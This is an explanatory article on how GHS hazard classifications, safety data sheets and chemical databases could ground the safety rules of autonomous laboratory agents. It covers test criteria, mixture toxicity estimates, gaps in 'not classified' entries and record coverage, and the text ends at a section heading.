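# Chemical hazard classifications and databases as a basis for the safety rules of autonomous science agents

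## What does it mean to base an agent's safety rules on a hazard classification?

An autonomous science agent is an AI system that plans experiments and carries them out through laboratory equipment, with little or no human approval of individual steps. In a chemistry laboratory, such an agent handles flammable and toxic substances, so its operators give it safety constraints, which are rules that forbid an action, limit it, or require approval for it. These rules tend to use chemists' terms, as in "Do not mix incompatible chemicals" or "Do not heat an unstable substance without approval." A chemist knows roughly how to follow them, but software can enforce them only if someone has first grounded "incompatible" and "unstable", which means tying each term to a record, a measurement or a test that a program can check.

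The obvious source of records for an agent's safety rules is hazard classification, which assigns a substance or mixture to defined hazard classes and categories by stated criteria. Many countries take their criteria from the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), the United Nations scheme for classifying and labelling chemicals. Other sources include databases of dangerous reactions and, more recently, formal ontologies. Most of these sources were built for human readers, such as warehouse workers and fire crews. Whether an agent's rules can be based on them depends on how a rule is turned into a decision and on what the records contain when the decision is made.

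### Chemistry agents in late 2026

Most of these agents work in self-driving laboratories, where automated equipment runs experiments and an algorithm uses the results to choose the next ones. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the basic cycle as representing the current state of knowledge, selecting an experiment, translating it into an executable protocol, running it, and updating the model. Language models increasingly operate the software that connects these steps. They need to be more reliable in this role than when they only write text, because a wrong command to a machine can create a safety hazard as well as mislead people.

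One of the larger demonstrations came in June 2026, when OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* described three months of work with the company Molecule.one, whose system Maria connects a chemistry AI to a laboratory that runs reactions at microlitre scale. The language model GPT-5.4 was given the open-ended goal of improving one of several important reaction classes, and it proposed adding mild oxidants to the Chan–Lam coupling, which forms carbon–nitrogen bonds. Maria turned the plan into laboratory instructions and ran 10,080 reactions, and the mean yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. OpenAI calls the workflow near-autonomous because chemists still picked four proposals for testing, corrected the experimental plans, helped prepare reagents, and repeated key runs by hand.

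Google DeepMind's project with the same laboratory was quicker, taking 31 days from conception to a validated process for joining common molecular building blocks in a single vessel, according to Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery*. Сизов (2026) gives the timetable in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*. Work began on 2 October, and within three days Google's Gemini 4 and Maria had produced an idea and a detailed plan. On 12 October Maria took half an hour to lay out 384 experiments, which chemists then adjusted, and the robots ran them two days later. Nearly all failed. Chemists tested the products themselves to find out why and had the system change one ingredient. In the next batch, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded.

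The agent at the University of Toronto had a narrower job but more autonomy. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) connected it to an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass. Once a researcher had approved the campaign's limits, the agent could submit and interpret measurements without further approval. The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results. Liu and colleagues add that an agent can be involved in a laboratory without preparing the samples.

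People still choose what to pursue, review plans, prepare materials and confirm results, but a chemist less often looks at each vessel just before something goes into it. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic materials from powders, robots bake samples in ovens past midnight with nobody in the room. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that if a rack jams, a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack alert and tries to fix the problem from bed.

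### Hazard, risk and the kinds of record

Hazard is the capacity of a substance, mixture or process to cause harm. Risk is how likely and how severe that harm is, given the quantity, conditions and exposure. For example, azobisisobutyronitrile (AIBN), a white powder that chemists use to start polymerizations, breaks down when warm and gives off nitrogen and heat. AIBN has this hazard in any quantity, but the risk varies greatly with the amount and conditions. A 50-kilogram package of the dry powder in a hot warehouse can heat itself until it catches fire, while chemists routinely heat a few milligrams dissolved in toluene to 70 °C.

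A hazard classification describes the harm a substance can cause. Under the GHS, AIBN is a self-reactive substance and carries H242, "Heating may cause a fire", one of the system's standard coded phrases, called hazard statements. The classification doesn't include how much AIBN is in a particular vial, because the people who assign it can't know that. The supplier repeats the classification in a safety data sheet, the standard document on a product's hazards and handling, and adds advice on storage and use.

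Reactivity databases collect records or rules about dangerous reactions of chemicals, alone or with others, so they can cover a pair of substances that are each fairly safe on their own. An ontology is a machine-readable account of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them. It might contain the statements that AIBN is an azo compound, that azo compounds can decompose, and that heating is a process with a temperature. Software can use an ontology to connect a planned step with a hazard recorded elsewhere under another name, but the ontology supplies no test results of its own.

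Hazard classifications and databases can plausibly help prevent accidental chemical harm, such as fires, explosions, toxic releases and poisonings. They don't help much against deliberate misuse, because someone who tricks an agent into designing a route to a poison wants a hazardous chemical, and an accurate entry would only confirm that they had found one. Even a perfect set of records would describe only the chemicals. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the literature on self-driving laboratories treats safety as a property of interactions among software, hardware, materials, people and procedures.

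### From a rule to a decision

Suppose an agent has the rule "do not heat an unstable substance without approval" and plans to warm a vial to 70 °C. To apply the rule, software has to identify the substance, look up its record, interpret the entry, compare it with the planned conditions, and then allow or block the heating. Each operation can fail differently, and later operations usually don't detect an earlier failure.

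A registry number on a supplier's label may not be enough to identify a chemical's hazards, because one number can cover forms that behave differently. United Nations transport rules require temperature control for pure AIBN but not for a paste of AIBN in water, though the compound in both is the same. Once a reaction has started, the label no longer shows what the vessel contains. Liu and colleagues mixed p-toluidine, a simple aromatic amine, with six oxidant systems at several strengths. Depending on the mix, they could get the dye they wanted, other oxidation products, or very little of the dye even though the starting material was gone. They took the measurements to find out what each well contained, so a safety rule could not have used that information beforehand. Two of the 28 wells gave no usable data, and the agent flagged them as possible failed transfers, so those wells may not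 have contained what the plan specified. Laboratories can also be wrong about their own products. Sisson recounts that outside researchers questioned whether the materials in a prominent 2023 paper from the A-Lab were really new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the paper was later corrected.

An agent cannot look up a compound's hazard classification if the compound has no hazard record, which will be common for an agent built to discover things. Chemists would call such a compound novel, and it usually has no record because nobody has made or tested it before. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that most of the structures the Gemini–Maria process delivers do not appear exactly in two large commercial catalogues, Enamine REAL and Freedom Space 5.0, which list compounds for sale or made to order. These catalogues hold no hazard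 tests, but a compound that no supplier offers is unlikely to have been through a fire test.

Even when a substance has a record, whoever writes the rule must decide which hazard classes count as "unstable". The GHS has no general class of that name, but it has explosives, self-reactive substances, organic peroxides and chemically unstable gases, among others. Blank entries are a bigger problem because they can mean two different things. A substance with no statement about heating may be below the criteria, which means that someone tested or assessed it for that hazard and found that it did not qualify. Or it may be unclassified because the data are missing, inconclusive or in conflict. A database that stores only positive findings doesn't distinguish between the two, so a program that treats every blank as "safe" will heat untested compounds as well as those found not to qualify.

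The next step is to compare the classification with the plan, but H242 contains no temperature. A more useful figure for AIBN is its self-accelerating decomposition temperature, at which a packaged substance starts to heat itself faster than it can lose the heat. This is about 50 °C for a 50-kilogram package. Software that compares that figure with the planned 70 °C will block a routine polymerization. Ignoring the figure because the sample is small gives the right result here, but someone would have to check that reasoning again for a larger vessel, a different solvent or a blocked vent. *ChemTriage* (2026), which uses language models to review synthesis plans before anyone runs them, therefore treats materials, equipment and procedure as interdependent.

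The term "heat" needs grounding too. *Nottingham develops self-driving laboratory for advanced materials discovery* (Attwood, 2026) describes a laboratory at the University of Nottingham where robots prepare a precursor solution and move it to a high-temperature furnace, while an algorithm picks the compositions. Heating is essential to this work, so a rule that required approval for every instance would stop the laboratory. But a rule that checked only commands to the heater would miss a mixture that warms itself by reacting.

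Finally, a rule based on a hazard classification has to be enforced. In Toronto the agent could not reach the instrument directly; each request went through software checks, which issued 12 automatic refusals in the first 52 minutes. These checks were simple in one respect, because the approved limits concerned matters such as the injection volume, the number of injections and the permitted wells. A program cannot count instability the way it counts injections. The approval procedure could also be bypassed. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record, outside the approval procedure. Nothing dangerous resulted, but a hazard limit stored in the same way could have been changed in the same way.

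### Completeness and precision

These are failures of completeness or precision. A classification is complete if it has an entry for every substance, mixture and condition the agent may meet, and precise if the entry settles the particular decision. AIBN has an entry, so the classification is complete for it as a substance, but "Heating may cause a fire" does not settle what to do with a few milligrams at 70 °C. A compound that a robot has just made for the first time has no entry, so the classification is incomplete and there is nothing to judge for precision.

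Mixtures make completeness very hard to achieve. A storeroom with 500 chemicals contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 possible pairs, before considering a third ingredient, the proportions or the temperature. Nobody will test them all, so the usual solution is to write entries for whole families of chemicals, which improves coverage but tends to reduce precision. For example, a rule that forbids mixing any oxidizer with any organic compound would block all 24 wells containing an oxidant on the Toronto plate, leaving only the four controls. Oxidizers and organic compounds can react violently, but the rule is useless for deciding about this plate, where each of those wells held 0.2 millilitres of liquid with about 0.2 milligrams of p-toluidine in it.

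One could accept the false alarms and escalate every doubtful case, which means stopping the action and passing the decision to a qualified person. This works if doubtful cases are few. If 1% of the reactions in OpenAI's project had triggered escalation one at a time, chemists would have been interrupted about 100 times. After enough false alarms, people start approving requests without looking at them.

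A trained chemist can work with vague hazard entries because they only need to prompt the chemist's own judgment. On reading "Heating may cause a fire", a chemist considers the amount, the solvent and whether the vessel can vent, then tries the reaction on a small scale, watches it, and turns off the heat if something looks wrong. Chemists used the same kind of judgment in their largest correction to the experimental plans in OpenAI's project. They dropped dimethyl sulfoxide, a common solvent, because they were concerned that it could react with the stronger oxidants in the comparison. Since another solvent would do, they did not need to set a threshold for "could react" or decide whether they were worried about an accident or a spoiled experiment.

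A program has to return allow, block or escalate, however vague the hazard entry is. A programmer therefore makes the judgement that a chemist would otherwise make at the bench, months earlier and for every experiment at once, without seeing any of them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes how VERID, a Google system for laboratory robots, encodes chemical compatibility tables as limits that software enforces in a simulation before the robot moves. The software enforces these limits exactly, but the protection is only as good as the tables. VERID remains a research prototype, and 张 (2026) reports in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* that researchers still check its protocols and supervise the robot. Their written corrections go into a training archive, which makes some of the experts' previously unwritten knowledge machine-readable.

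That archive can only hold what the experts noticed, and experts miss things too. The 384 experiments in the Gemini–Maria project failed because two starting ingredients, present in nearly all of them, were incompatible. Neither the system nor the chemists who had adjusted the plan caught this beforehand. The incompatibility ruined the reactions but put no one in danger. On a safety data sheet, "incompatible" can also mean that mixing two substances could start a fire.

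## How do the official systems decide that a chemical is hazardous?

The hazard warnings on a safety data sheet are based on a GHS classification. The GHS is a set of criteria, not a list of hazardous chemicals. In most countries, the manufacturer or importer of a product applies these criteria by gathering and reviewing the existing data and comparing them with the cut-offs for each kind of hazard. Before the United Nations first published the GHS in 2003, countries used different cut-offs, so the same chemical could count as flammable in one country but not in another.

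### Classes, categories and codes

The tenth edition of the United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023) has 17 chapters on physical hazards such as explosives and flammable liquids, ten on health hazards such as acute toxicity and cancer, and two on environmental hazards. Most hazard classes have several categories, with Category 1 the most hazardous. A category usually comes with a pictogram, the signal word "Danger" or "Warning", and a hazard statement. The first digit of the statement's code is 2 for physical hazards, 3 for health hazards and 4 for environmental hazards.

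These codes are the easiest part of the GHS for software to read, but a single code can cover hazards of different severity. "Fatal if swallowed" (H300) covers both Category 1 and Category 2 of acute oral toxicity, although their cut-offs differ by a factor of ten. The statement on AIBN, "Heating may cause a fire" (H242), covers four types of self-reactive substance. Some have explosive properties in laboratory tests, while others show little or no effect when heated in a closed container. An agent's rules should therefore use the class and category wherever the record includes them.

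"Category 1" means different things for different hazards. For acute toxicity, it means that a small dose kills. For carcinogens, the category depends on the strength of the evidence. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in people, 1B is for those presumed to, mostly from animal studies, and 2 is for suspected carcinogens. A weak carcinogen with good human evidence therefore belongs in a higher category (1A) than a potent one with thin evidence (2). A rule that requires approval for "anything in Category 1" mixes a ranking of potency with a ranking of evidence.

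### Tests for physical hazards

Physical hazards are best suited to classification by a program, because the GHS specifies the test for most of them. A liquid is flammable if its flash point is 93 °C or lower. The flash point is the lowest temperature at which a liquid gives off enough vapour to ignite in a standard apparatus. The two most hazardous categories also depend on the temperature at which the liquid starts to boil.

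| Category | Flash point | Initial boiling point | Hazard statement | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | below 23 °C | 35 °C or lower | H224, Extremely flammable liquid and vapour | diethyl ether |
| 2 | below 23 °C | above 35 °C | H225, Highly flammable liquid and vapour | acetone |
| 3 | 23 to 60 °C | any | H226, Flammable liquid and vapour | acetic acid |
| 4 | above 60 °C, up to 93 °C | any | H227, Combustible liquid | dimethyl sulfoxide |

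The method used to measure a liquid's flash point can change its hazard category. An open-cup apparatus generally gives a higher reading than a closed one, so the classifier subtracts 5.6 °C from an open-cup result. For a mixture, the classifier may calculate the flash point instead of measuring it, but only if the result is at least 5 °C above the relevant cut-off. The calculation works for up to six volatile components, but nobody has validated it for compounds containing halogens, sulfur or phosphorus. This rules out using it for mixtures that contain common laboratory solvents such as dichloromethane or dimethyl sulfoxide.

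Several other hazard classes are also defined by specific tests. A solid is pyrophoric if it ignites within five minutes of meeting air. A substance counts as emitting flammable gas in contact with water if it gives off more than one litre per kilogram per hour. To test an oxidizing liquid, a laboratory mixes it with an equal mass of cellulose, heats the mixture in a closed vessel and times the rise in pressure. The liquid qualifies if the pressure rises at least as fast as it does with 65% nitric acid. Where the test disagrees with experience of handling an oxidizer, the United Nations criteria give precedence to judgement based on that experience, so a program that stores the test result still needs a person to supply the experience.

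### Self-reactive substances

For an agent with a rule about "unstable" substances, the most relevant class is often self-reactive substances. These are liquids or solids that can decompose and release a lot of heat even without air. The class has seven types, A to G. In its package, type A can detonate or burn rapidly, and type B can undergo a thermal explosion. Types C to F are progressively milder. Type G shows no effect in the tests and has no pictogram, signal word or hazard statement, so a program that reads labels would miss it. A self-reactive substance needs temperature control if its self-accelerating decomposition temperature is 55 °C or lower. AIBN is type C, and this temperature is about 50 °C for pure AIBN, so it has to be transported under temperature control.

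Explosives, organic peroxides and most oxidizers have classes of their own and stay out of this one. Any other substance is exempt if either of these statements is true:

- its heat of decomposition is less than 300 joules per gram;
- its self-accelerating decomposition temperature is above 75 °C for a 50-kilogram package.

European Union law has the same two limits, as REACH Online's *Classification criteria* shows.

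A decomposition that releases 300 joules per gram would heat a typical organic liquid by roughly 150 °C if no heat escaped, since the liquid needs about 2 joules to warm one gram by 1 °C. The temperature limit matters more in a laboratory, though, because it exempts a substance however much heat it can release. A compound that gives off 1,500 joules per gram but has a self-accelerating decomposition temperature of 90 °C isn't classified as self-reactive under the GHS. Unless it qualifies as an explosive or in another class, its safety data sheet may carry no hazard statement about heating. The limit is sensible for transport, because a drum in a lorry will rarely reach 75 °C. But chemists often run reactions above 100 °C, and at that temperature the absence of H242 is no evidence that the compound is stable.

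Classifiers can skip the self-reactive tests if the molecule contains no chemical groups associated with explosive or self-reactive behaviour. *Appendix B*, which contains the workplace criteria of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), exempts an organic substance that does contain such groups from the explosives class if its decomposition releases less than 500 joules per gram and begins below 500 °C. It also exempts a mixture of an inorganic oxidizer with organic material if the mixture contains less than 15% of a Category 1 or 2 oxidizer, or less than 30% of a Category 3 oxidizer. These limits are more useful than a ban on mixing any oxidizer with anything organic, but they only determine whether a product counts as an explosive, and a mixture with 10% oxidizer could still get hot enough to boil over.

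Classification can also depend on the package. Self-heating substances react slowly with air and catch fire only in bulk, after hours or days. To test a powder, a laboratory puts cubes of it in an oven. In one possible result, a 10-centimetre cube heats dangerously at 140 °C but not at 120 °C, and a 2.5-centimetre cube does not heat dangerously at 140 °C. The powder is then in Category 2 if the package holds more than three cubic metres, and is not classified as self-heating in any smaller package. A database that stores only one of these classifications therefore has to include the package size.

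### Health and environmental hazards

According to a staff guide from the Swiss university EPFL (2020), laboratories use the UN's *Manual of Tests and Criteria* for physical hazards and guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development for health and environmental hazards. For the latter, the GHS accepts any scientifically sound, validated method. More importantly for an agent, the GHS does not require testing. A pesticide law may require animal studies, but under the GHS alone a supplier can classify a chemical from whatever data already exist.

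Acute toxicity covers death and other serious effects soon after a single or short exposure. The usual measure is the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals in a test, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. Where there is no LD50, the classifier can use another figure with the same role, and the general name for both is the acute toxicity estimate (ATE). These are the cut-offs for swallowing:

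| Category | ATE, mg/kg | Hazard statement | Stand-in value if only the category is known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | up to 5 | H300, Fatal if swallowed | 0.5 |
| 2 | above 5, up to 50 | H300, Fatal if swallowed | 5 |
| 3 | above 50, up to 300 | H301, Toxic if swallowed | 100 |
| 4 | above 300, up to 2,000 | H302, Harmful if swallowed | 500 |
| 5 | above 2,000, up to 5,000 | H303, May be harmful if swallowed | 2,500 |

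For a 250-gram rat, the upper limit of Category 2 is a dose of 12.5 milligrams. Skin contact and inhalation have separate cut-offs, and a substance can be in a different category for each. Inhalation cut-offs are based on four hours of exposure. If a study lasted one hour, the classifier divides the lethal concentration by 2 for gases and vapours and by 4 for dusts and mists. A vapour with a one-hour value of 3 milligrams per litre is therefore in Category 2, because its corrected value is 1.5. Software that copies the 3 without the exposure time would put the vapour in Category 3 and understate the hazard.

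Other health classes depend less on a single number. A substance is corrosive to skin if up to four hours of contact destroys tissue through the outer layer of skin and into the layer below in at least one test animal. For cancer, reproductive toxicity and several other hazards, experts weigh animal studies, laboratory tests and human cases together. One good positive study can be enough for classification, and positive animal results can still count even if nobody has reported harm in people. Competent reviewers may still disagree about how good a study is.

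The environmental classes cover harm to aquatic life and, in the tenth edition, to the ozone layer. The aquatic criteria combine toxicity to fish, crustaceans and algae with data on whether the substance breaks down and whether it builds up in organisms. These records matter when an agent decides which waste container to use for a flask's contents, but an agent that considers only explosions and poisonings might ignore them.

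### Mixtures and ingredients of unknown toxicity

Most bottles in a laboratory contain mixtures, and few of them have test results of their own. If there are results for the whole mixture, the classifier uses those. Otherwise the classifier looks for a similar mixture with test data, for example a more concentrated version of the same product. If that fails too, the acute toxicity of the mixture comes from a formula:

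100 / ATE(mix) = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the percentage of ingredient i and ATEᵢ is its acute toxicity estimate. The sum leaves out ingredients that are presumably harmless, such as water and sugar. It also leaves out any ingredient below 1% unless there is reason to think that such a small amount matters, which is most likely with ingredients in Categories 1 and 2.

Suppose a solution is 10% an ingredient with an acute oral toxicity estimate of 50 mg/kg, and the rest is water. Dividing the ingredient's percentage by its estimate gives 10 / 50 = 0.2, and dividing 100 by that result gives an estimate of 500 mg/kg for the solution. This puts the solution in Category 4, although the ingredient is in Category 2.

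Now suppose that the solution is only 45% water, and that another 45% consists of ingredients with no toxicity data. When ingredients of unknown toxicity make up more than 10% of a mixture, the classifier subtracts their share from the 100:

(100 − C(unknown)) / ATE(mix) = Σ (Cᵢ / ATEᵢ)

The left side becomes 55 / ATE(mix) while the sum on the right is still 0.2. The corrected estimate is 55 / 0.2 = 275 mg/kg, which is in Category 3.

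Dividing 55 by 0.2 gives the estimate for the known part of the mixture alone, so the correction in effect assumes that the unknown part is equally toxic on average, which is not the worst case. If the unknown ingredients turned out to have an estimate of 5 mg/kg, the sum would be 10/50 + 45/5 = 9.2, and the mixture would have an estimate of about 11 mg/kg, which is in Category 2. For a mixture of 45% unknown ingredients and 55% water, the sum is zero and the formula gives no estimate. The GHS therefore requires the label or the safety data sheet to state what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity, but an agent that reads only hazard codes would miss this statement.

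The result also depends on how detailed the toxic ingredient's record is. If the classifier knows only the ingredient's category, it uses the GHS stand-in value from the last column of the table above. For Category 2 that value is 5 mg/kg, which lowers the estimate for the solution with 90% water from 500 mg/kg to 50 mg/kg. A program that has only the code H300 can't tell Category 1 from Category 2, so a cautious programmer would have it assume Category 1, the more toxic category.

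| Information about the toxic ingredient | Rest of the mixture | ATE of the mixture, mg/kg | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured estimate, 50 mg/kg | 90% water | 500 | 4 |
| Measured estimate, 50 mg/kg | 45% water, 45% unknown | 275 | 3 |
| "Category 2" only | 90% water | 50 | 2 |
| "H300" only, treated as Category 1 | 90% water | 5 | 1 |

So the same solution of one ingredient in water can be classified in Category 4, 2 or 1, depending on whether the database kept the number, the category or the code. A database built for an agent should keep the number.

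The formula adds up the ingredients' toxicities. Under the United Nations text, evaluators should also consider any information that ingredients strengthen each other's effects, but the formula has no term for this. Flammability and instability need their own methods. For example, two stable organic peroxides can form a less stable mixture, so the GHS requires a new measurement of the mixture's decomposition temperature.

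### What "not classified" can mean

A safety data sheet may say "not classified" for a hazard, or just leave the hazard out, for at least five different reasons.

The most reassuring reason for a substance to have no hazard classification is that someone assessed it against the criteria and found that it does not qualify, for example because a sound study gave an oral LD50 of 8,000 mg/kg. This is the only reason that shows the substance does not meet the criteria.

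Very often there are no data on a chemical's hazards. In that case, the GHS flow chart for acute toxicity ends at "Classification not possible". It ends at "Not classified" only if the data show that the substance falls outside every hazard category. Suppliers do not always distinguish between the two on their safety data sheets. According to the GHS chapter on skin damage, an absence of incidents does not show that a substance is harmless either, because the exposures are generally unknown.

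The data on a particular hazard may also be inconclusive, for example because two studies have opposite results or the only study is of poor quality. The substance is then unclassified for that hazard, as it would be if there were no data.

Sometimes a hazard class does not apply to a chemical. A solid cannot be a flammable liquid, and an organic peroxide is not in the self-reactive class because organic peroxides have their own class. A program that checks only the self-reactive class would therefore pass every organic peroxide.

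Finally, the authority whose rules govern the sheet may not have adopted the hazard class or category. Dimethyl sulfoxide has a flash point of about 89 °C, which makes it a Category 4 flammable liquid under the GHS. The European Union did not adopt Category 4, so a European sheet can correctly show no flammability classification for a liquid listed as combustible on an American sheet.

European law requires suppliers to explain some of these gaps. In the section on health effects, a supplier who writes "not classified" must state whether the data are lacking, inconclusive, impossible to obtain, or conclusive but insufficient for classification. Only in the last case should the supplier write "based on available data, the classification criteria are not met". If suppliers followed this rule reliably, a program could look for that sentence. Under the GHS guidance on safety data sheets, suppliers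 should also leave no blanks and state clearly when information is missing.

Under the guidance, a supplier whose test finds no decomposition should report the highest temperature reached, as in "no decomposition observed up to 200 °C". This is more useful to an agent than "not classified", because the agent could compare the reported temperature with a planned one, such as 120 °C.

### Which edition, and in which country?

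The GHS is not a treaty, and countries choose which of its classes and categories, called building blocks by the United Nations, to adopt. A country can leave out a whole class, or the milder categories within one, but it should not change the cut-offs, and if it adopts a category it should also adopt every more severe one. This makes the gaps less of a problem for an agent, because a country that covers acute toxicity at all will include Category 1, the most severe, and any missing categories will be milder ones.

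| Hazard | GHS, tenth edition | European Union | US workplace rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid with a flash point of 89 °C | Category 4 | no category | Category 4 |
| Oral LD50 of 3,000 mg/kg | Category 5 | no category | no category |
| High toxicity to fish | aquatic hazard | aquatic hazard | outside the rule |
| Hormone disruption in people | no class of its own | separate class since 2023 | no class of its own |

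The last row shows hazard classes that the EU added in 2023, going beyond the GHS. They cover substances that disrupt hormones in people or wildlife, substances that persist in the environment and build up in organisms, and substances that persist and move easily through water. Their hazard statements have European codes, such as EUH380 for "May cause endocrine disruption in humans". Software that recognizes only the standard UN codes will miss these statements.

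The United States updated its workplace rule in May 2024, mainly to match the seventh edition of the GHS, from 2017. The new rule added a class for desensitized explosives, which are wetted or diluted to suppress their explosive properties, and divided the top category of flammable gases in two. By then the United Nations had replaced the numbered divisions of the explosives class with Categories 1, 2A, 2B and 2C, but the American rule still uses the divisions. A program that searches for "explosive, Category 1" will therefore find nothing on an American safety data sheet for TNT. China's 2013 standard for self-reactive substances refers to an even older edition of the GHS, the fourth, according to Code of China's *Rules for classification and labelling of chemicals*.

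Transport rules are much more uniform. All the main international codes for moving dangerous goods by sea, air, road, rail and inland waterway changed together on 1 January 2025 (United Nations, 2025). But transport rules cover fewer hazards. They leave out long-term effects such as cancer, and for swallowed poisons they stop at 300 mg/kg, so a bottle labelled "Harmful if swallowed" can arrive in a box with no toxicity mark.

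The eleventh and latest edition of the GHS came out on 12 September 2025. CIRS Group's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* lists global warming potential among its additions, and the old ozone chapter now has a broader title, *Hazardous to the atmospheric system* (UNECE, 2025). The edition also clarifies the criteria for aerosols, according to Trace One's *Europe*. These changes have little bearing on whether an agent should heat a vial. The twelfth edition may matter more, because CIRS Group reports that draft amendments from July 2026 refine the boundaries of the explosives class and the treatment of substances with several physical hazards.

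A new edition comes out every two years, and national laws are several editions apart, so a hazard category is hard to interpret without knowing which country and edition it comes from. A database for an agent should record both next to each classification. Otherwise the software cannot determine whether a category is missing because of a finding about the chemical or because a legislature chose not to adopt that category.

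### What the GHS leaves out by design

The GHS classifies products as people sell and store them. It defines a mixture as two or more substances that do not react with each other, and the product being evaluated must be stable. If a reaction during manufacture creates a new product, that product needs its own classification. The contents of a flask in the middle of a reaction are therefore not a mixture under this definition, and the GHS has no criteria for them. Chemists dropped dimethyl sulfoxide from OpenAI's project because of a concern that no GHS category for it could have covered.

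The classification tests cover reactions with only a few materials: air, water, cellulose, steel and aluminium. The European Union adds some warnings, including EUH031, "Contact with acids liberates toxic gas", which appears on bleach. The American rule of 2024 also requires suppliers to consider the products of chemical reactions in known or reasonably anticipated uses. That should help with a two-part glue, because its maker knows what the customer will mix, but it is less likely to help when an agent combines a reagent with something no customer has tried before.

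Some dangerous reactions have no hazard class in the GHS. Acrylic acid, for example, can polymerize and heat up until its container bursts. The United Nations test manual has procedures for polymerizing substances, because transport law regulates them, but the tenth edition of the GHS has no class for them. The GHS also has no class for combustible dusts, though an annex gives guidance on them.

The classifications also leave out process conditions. Flash points and boiling points refer to normal atmospheric pressure, and the data on a safety sheet generally refer to 20 °C. The European classification of dimethyl sulfoxide correctly shows no flammability, but if an agent heats it to 110 °C in an open vessel, it is above its flash point and its vapour can ignite like that of a flammable solvent at room temperature.

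The official systems account for quantity mostly through the size of the package, as they do for self-heating powders, rather than the amount on the bench. On the safety data sheet, suppliers should list some of the figures that would help assess that amount, including the flash point and, for substances that may decompose, the decomposition temperature. However, the guidance makes the decomposition energy optional, and without it nobody can work out how hot a given amount might get.

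Defenders of the GHS can reply that none of this is a defect, because the system was built for labels, not process decisions. The United Nations text supports them, since it limits classification to hazard and disclaims any intention to harmonize risk assessments. A manufacturer can't know whether a customer will dilute a compound or distil it, so it can't print a label that depends on the customer's plans. A worker or firefighter who finds a leaking drum also needs to know what harm the contents can do, regardless of their intended use.

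This is a good answer to the charge that the GHS is badly designed, but it also implies that a hazard category alone should not decide whether an agent may carry out a step. An annex to the GHS on consumer products gives an example of how to take exposure into account. It describes the approach of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, which first asks whether a product meets the criteria for a long-term hazard and then estimates how much of it a user would be exposed to. For cancer, the commission recommends a warning if the added lifetime risk is more than one in a million. An agent's software could work in the same order, using the GHS to find the hazards of each ingredient and then checking the amount, the temperature and the other contents of the vessel. To check the other contents, it needs records of how the ingredients react with each other.

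## How many chemicals have been classified, and do the records agree?

A program can check a planned step against a chemical's GHS category only if someone has assigned one. Most known chemicals have no assigned category, although the unclassified share looks much smaller among those that laboratories buy and use. When several suppliers or governments have classified the same chemical, their classifications often differ.

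### How many chemicals have a hazard record?

CAS, the division of the American Chemical Society that gives chemicals their registry numbers, lists over 290 million substances. PubChem, the free chemical database of the US National Institutes of Health, has 119 million compounds (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *PubChem 2025 update*).

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) lists far fewer substances in its inventory of the hazard classifications that suppliers must report for the European market. In May 2025 the inventory held about 7 million supplier classifications for roughly 350,000 substances, according to National Law Review's *ECHA's Redesigned C&L Inventory Available in ECHA CHEM* (2025). It also held more than 4,400 harmonised classifications, which the European Union sets and suppliers must use.

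PubChem had GHS data for 5,130 compounds in March 2016 (Kim, 2016) and for more than 103,000 a year later (ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety, *Update on chemical safety information on PubChem*, 2017). The roughly 98,000 added compounds were not all tested in that year. PubChem aggregates information but does not curate it, as Evan Bolton, who works on PubChem, explained (reported by the safety website ILPI, 2015). Its count can therefore jump whenever it imports another organisation's list, and matching entries in PubChem and ECHA's inventory may be copies of a single judgement.

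The shares depend heavily on the total number of chemicals used to calculate them. CAS also offers CAS Common Chemistry, a free collection of nearly 500,000 common and frequently regulated chemicals. The shares in the last column of the table are calculated as if this collection included every substance with a hazard record, so the true shares are lower.

| Hazard records | Number | Share of the CAS Registry | Highest possible share of CAS Common Chemistry |
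| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECHA inventory, 2025 | 350,000 | 0.12% | 70% |
| PubChem compounds with GHS data, 2017 | 103,000 | 0.04% | 21% |
| Harmonised EU classifications, 2025 | 4,400 | 0.0015% | 0.9% |

The full registry is a poor denominator for most purposes because few people will ever handle most of the substances in it. *CAS REGISTRY approaches 50 millionth registration*, from analytica-world, reports that a CAS executive then named patents as the main source of new substances. Many compounds in patents never go on sale. An agent that orders its reagents from a catalogue will therefore find hazard records for much more than 0.12% of them.

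Coverage falls as an agent makes novel compounds that have no classification. Suppose a laboratory has 500 reagents and 460 of them have a supplier classification, which is 92% coverage. If the agent makes ten novel, unclassified compounds a day, then after 50 days it has handled 1,000 substances and coverage has fallen to 46%. A laboratory should therefore measure coverage separately for what it buys and what it makes.

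ECHA's inventory also includes substances that are not classified as hazardous. Suppliers must report every hazardous substance they sell, as well as any substance that European law requires them to register for other reasons (Atlason, 2013, *Classification and Labelling Inventory*). Substances in the second group may be entered as "not classified", with a reason. The figure of 350,000 therefore counts every substance for which a supplier has submitted an entry, whether or not it is classified as hazardous.

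### Coverage by hazard

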